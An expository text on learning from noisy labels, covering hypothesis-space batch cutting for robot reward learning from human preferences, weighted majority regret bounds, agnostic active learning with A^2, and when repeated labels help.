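Wrong labels are hard to avoid when a robot learns from human preferences. A reward function scores each step of the robot's movement, and the robot plans movements with a high total score. Writing such a function by hand is difficult, so a person can instead compare pairs of recorded movements, and the learner looks for a reward function that ranks them the same way. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, treat this as a version-space problem in which some of the person's answers are wrong.

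Here an instance is a pair of movements $(\xi^0, \xi^1)$, and the label is 1 if the person considers $\xi^1$ at least as good as $\xi^0$. Each setting $\theta$ of the reward function's parameters gives the two movements total rewards $J_\theta(\xi^0)$ and $J_\theta(\xi^1)$, and so labels the pair too. If the person answers 1, the learner keeps only the settings with

$$J_\theta(\xi^1) \ge J_\theta(\xi^0).$$

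Each answer therefore cuts the space of parameters in two and discards one side. The cut is flat when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and generally curved when the reward is a neural network.

The learner asks questions in batches of $N$. The strict version of the method keeps only the reward functions that agree with all $N$ answers. The method assumes that the person's own reward function is in the class, but one wrong answer removes it, except in the case of a tie.

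To prevent this, the learner picks a share $\gamma$ of false answers to tolerate. It keeps every setting that agrees with at least $(1-\gamma)N$ answers in the batch, rounded down. With ten answers and $\gamma = 0.2$, a setting needs to agree with at least eight. If at most two answers in each batch are false, the person's reward function agrees with at least eight, so the learner keeps it.

The same rule works for thresholds. Take the batch $(4,0), (3,1), (4,1)$ and allow one false label:

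| Concepts | Labels they agree with |
|---|---|
| $f_1, f_2, f_3$ | 1 of 3 |
| $f_4$ | 2 of 3 |
| $f_5, f_6, f_7, f_8$ | 2 of 3 |

Strict elimination leaves no concepts, while the cautious rule keeps $f_4, \dots, f_8$, including the target. But correct labels are less useful under the cautious rule. Strict elimination would identify $f_5$ from the correct batch $(3,1), (4,1), (5,0)$, whereas the cautious rule would again keep all five concepts.

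The result now also depends on how the examples are grouped. Given two false labels, the learner removes the target if both fall in the same batch of three and keeps it otherwise.

### What the guarantee requires

The limit on false answers has to hold in every batch, so a correct estimate of the average error rate is not enough. Suppose each answer is false independently with probability 20%. A batch of ten then has more than two false answers 32% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the person's reward function is sure to survive ten batches only if none of them exceeds the limit, which has a probability of about 2%. This probability rises to 28% with $\gamma = 0.3$ and 94% with $\gamma = 0.5$, but each cut removes much less with a larger $\gamma$.

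Xie and colleagues also bound the number of questions, using essentially the same argument that bounds CAL's label requests in terms of the disagreement coefficient. Their bound assumes that all answers are true. They expect a more cautious learner to need more questions, but don't bound how many.

In the experiments, the reward functions are neural networks with three hidden layers of 256 units, so the learner can't store the whole set of surviving parameters. Instead, it keeps a sample of 16 networks, which it finds by optimizing a smooth approximation of the voting rule and then discarding any that fail the exact rule. It asks about a pair of movements only if at least five of the 16 networks favour each movement. The robot plans with the networks' average reward.

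A computer program answered in place of the person. It ranked movements by a known reward function and gave a certain percentage of false answers. The baseline adapted an earlier method, PEBBLE, and fitted three networks to all the answers with a probabilistic model of preferences. The table gives the average score over five runs, measured with the true reward function.

| Task | Score when planning with the true reward | Method | 0% false | 10% false | 20% false | 30% false |
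|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 148.6 | Baseline | 143.3 | 101.4 | 52.3 | 42.8 |
| | | Batch cutting | 137.8 | 137.0 | 130.7 | 111.3 |
| Make a two-legged figure walk | 472.9 | Baseline | 444.4 | 421.2 | 401.8 | 277.0 |
| | | Batch cutting | 459.4 | 441.4 | 447.1 | 417.2 |
| Make a humanoid stand up | 210.1 | Baseline | 107.0 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 69.3 |
| | | Batch cutting | 134.7 | 148.0 | 117.9 | 106.5 |

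With 30% false answers, batch cutting does far better on the first two tasks. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, the humanoid scored higher with 10% false answers than with none, but the standard deviation with none was 30.5.

The two methods also differ in how many networks they use and how they fit them, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of caution, but a separate test on the walking task does. With 20% false answers, strict cutting ($\gamma = 0$) did much worse than cautious cutting, while $\gamma = 0.3$ did about as well as the correct value, 0.2, so overestimating the error rate somewhat was much safer than ignoring errors. In the main experiments, $\gamma$ always equalled the true rate of false answers, which a learner would not normally know.

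### Lowering a concept's weight

A learner can also tolerate errors by keeping every concept but lowering its weight after each disagreement with a label. In the weighted majority algorithm of Littlestone and Warmuth, every concept starts with weight 1, and each disagreement multiplies its weight by a fixed factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0 would be strict elimination. The learner predicts 1 with probability equal to the share of the total weight on concepts that label the instance 1.

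Suppose the factor is $1/2$ and the labels are $(4,0), (3,1), (4,1)$. Then $f_4, \dots, f_8$ have weight $1/2$, and $f_1, f_2, f_3$ have weight $1/4$. Two more correct labels, $(4,1)$ and $(5,0)$, leave the target $f_5$ at $1/2$ and reduce every other weight to $1/4$ or less, so the target has the largest weight even though it disagreed with a label.

If labels can be arbitrary, no learner has a mistake bound. The learner therefore aims for low regret, the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best concept in the class.

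Low regret requires a limit on the adversary as well. Suppose the class contains only the two constant functions, and the adversary chooses each label after seeing the prediction. The adversary can make the learner wrong in all $T$ rounds, while the better constant is wrong in at most $T/2$. Ben-David and colleagues therefore assume that the adversary fixes each label before the learner makes its random prediction.

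With a suitable factor, the expected regret for $N$ concepts over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} T \ln N}.$$

For the eight thresholds and 1,200 rounds, this is about 35 mistakes. If the learner knows that the best concept makes at most $M$ mistakes, it can choose the factor accordingly and make at most

$$M + \sqrt{2M \ln N} + \ln N$$

mistakes on average. For the eight thresholds, this is about 18.5 when $M = 10$, and it falls to 2.1 when the data are realizable.

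For infinite classes, Ben-David and colleagues assign weights to simulated learners instead of to concepts. Let the class have Littlestone dimension $d$. For every choice of at most $d$ of the $T$ rounds, one simulated learner runs the SOA but reverses its prediction in the chosen rounds. It updates its version space as if its own predictions, including the reversed ones, were the true labels. If a concept $h$ were the target, the SOA would make at most $d$ mistakes, so the simulated learner that reverses exactly those predictions predicts the same labels as $h$ in every round. There are at most roughly $T^d$ simulated learners, which gives an expected regret of order $\sqrt{dT \ln T}$.

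The bounds are much lower if a target in the class produces the correct labels and each label is wrong independently with probability at most $\gamma < 1/2$. The learner can then count its mistakes against the correct labels, even though it never sees which ones those are. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the expected number is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{1 - 2\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

With 10% errors, the algorithm divides a concept's weight by 3 after each disagreement. For the eight thresholds, it makes at most 5.2 mistakes on average, however long the sequence is. Over 1,200 rounds, about 120 of the labels it learns from would be wrong.

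In infinite classes, even such random errors can make a mistake bound impossible. For example, a learner can learn the class of functions that equal 1 at a single point of an infinite set with at most one mistake when there are no errors, but with a fixed positive error rate, every learner can be forced to make on the order of $\log T$ mistakes in $T$ rounds.

### Removing only concepts that are clearly worse

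A learner that requests labels needs a region of disagreement, so it still has to remove concepts. *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019) describes a trade-off between shrinking the version space quickly and the risk of permanently losing the best concept. The usual solution is to compare the concepts' error rates over many examples.

This works for random errors because they keep the concepts in the right order on average, as *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* explains. Suppose each label is wrong with probability $\gamma$, and a concept has true error $e$. It disagrees with the given label if exactly one of the two is wrong, which has probability

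$$e(1-\gamma) + (1-e)\gamma = \gamma + (1-2\gamma)e.$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, the target disagrees with 10% of the labels, and a concept with true error 25% disagrees with 30%. The learner can therefore look for the concept with the fewest disagreements instead of one with none.

An adversary who chooses the errors can destroy this order. Suppose the point 4 has probability 20%, and the adversary reverses half of its labels. Then $f_4$ and $f_5$ both disagree with 10% of all labels, and the learner cannot tell them apart, however much data it has.

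*Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) introduced $A^2$, an algorithm that works with any kind of error, provided the labelled examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In each round, $A^2$ requests labels for random instances from the region of disagreement and uses them to compute a lower and an upper bound on each concept's error there. It removes a concept only if that concept's lower bound exceeds another's upper bound.

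For example, with 500 labels, Hoeffding's inequality puts the observed error rates of all eight thresholds within 8 percentage points of their true values, with probability at least 97%. If the best observed rate is 12%, its upper bound is 20%. The learner removes a threshold with an observed rate of 31%, because its lower bound of 23% is above 20%, but keeps one at 25%, whose lower bound is 17%.

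*If all the bounds are correct, $A^2$ never removes the best concept.* Outside the region of disagreement, all surviving concepts give the same labels and therefore have the same error. The concept with the lowest error overall also has the lowest error inside the region. Its lower bound there is at most its true error, which is at most the true error of any other survivor, which is at most that survivor's upper bound. So the condition for removing it is never met. $\square$

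*Activized Learning* uses the same fact in an algorithm that infers labels outside the region instead of requesting them. Some inferred labels may be wrong, but each one counts for or against all surviving concepts equally, so it doesn't change the differences between their error rates.

### What tolerance costs in labels

Let $\nu$ be the error of the best concept. All of that concept's errors may lie inside the region of disagreement, so if the region has probability $Z$, the concept's error rate there can be as high as $\nu/Z$. With $\nu = 0.001$, this is 0.2% when the region covers half the distribution, 10% when it covers 1%, and 50% when it covers 0.2%, where the labels may be no better than coin tosses.

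For thresholds, Balcan and colleagues proved that $A^2$ needs only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels, up to smaller factors, if $\nu < \varepsilon/16$. The region of disagreement has probability at least $\varepsilon$ while the algorithm is running, so the best threshold's error inside it stays below $1/16$. Any threshold that differs from the best one on a quarter of the region has error at least $3/16$ there. A moderate number of labels can detect this difference in error, and removing these thresholds halves the region.

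If $\nu > \varepsilon$, the bound becomes

$$\frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. This matches a lower bound by Kääriäinen, so the exponential savings of binary search are impossible here. With $\nu = 0.1$, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.005 raises this quantity from 100 to 400. In a binary search without errors, the same improvement takes one more label.

Random errors are much less harmful. When each label is wrong independently at a fixed rate below one half, *Activized Learning* gives a bound of order $\theta \log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ on the number of labels a disagreement-based learner needs, where $\theta$ is the disagreement coefficient. The corresponding bound for a learner that labels randomly chosen examples is of order $(1/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

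Earlier general bounds for arbitrary errors also contained the disagreement coefficient or a similar quantity, so they guaranteed a reduction in labels only for some classes and distributions. In 2025, Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that the leading term does not need this quantity. For every class, the leading term is smaller than the number of randomly chosen labels a learner would need, by a factor proportional to $\nu$.

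### When another copy helps

Without errors, a second copy of an example leaves the version space unchanged. With independent errors, copies carry information. If each label is wrong with probability 10%, the majority of three labels for the same instance is wrong with probability

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028.$$

With five copies, this falls to 0.9%. A binary search among the eight thresholds needs three correct answers. If it requests each label once, it gets all three with probability 73%. Requesting each label three times raises this probability to 92% and uses nine labels, while requesting each five times raises it to 97% and uses 15.

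In a search with $k$ questions, repeating each question on the order of $\log(k/\delta)$ times is enough to keep the probability of any wrong answer below $\delta$. Kääriäinen proved more generally that any active learner for realizable data can be converted into one that tolerates random errors at a bounded rate. According to *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011), the conversion changes the number of labels only by constant and logarithmic factors.

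Copies can also help an adversary. Ben-David and colleagues prove their lower bound on regret with a sequence made almost entirely of repeats. The adversary follows a path down a complete mistake tree of depth $d$, presents each instance in a block of $T/d$ copies, and labels every copy by a fair coin toss. The learner is wrong half the time on average. In each block, one label comes up more often by chance, and the adversary follows the branch for that label. Some concept in the class therefore gives the more common label in every block, and it makes at least $\sqrt{dT/8}$ fewer mistakes than the learner on average. For the eight thresholds and 1,200 rounds, this is about 21, and the upper bound is 35.

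If the same error recurs on every copy, the extra copies add no information about the correct label. A person who misjudges two movements because they look alike may well misjudge them the same way next time. If so, the majority of three answers is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single answer. In *Online Evidence-Containment Prediction over Text Spans under Distinct Queries*, the system stores each label after checking it once. Checking again would add nothing because the verifier is exact, and it would not reveal a repeatable error if the verifier made one.

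On a line with a million points, most neighbours of a point share its correct label, so a majority vote among them can still reveal an isolated error unless the point is close to the threshold. With only seven points, the labels of the other points cannot distinguish $f_4$ from $f_5$, which differ only at 4.

A repeated error does more harm when the learner counts each copy as independent evidence. Three copies of the false example $(4,0)$ divide the weight of $f_5$ by 27 instead of 3. If batch cutting allows at most two false answers out of ten, three copies of one false answer remove the person's reward function.
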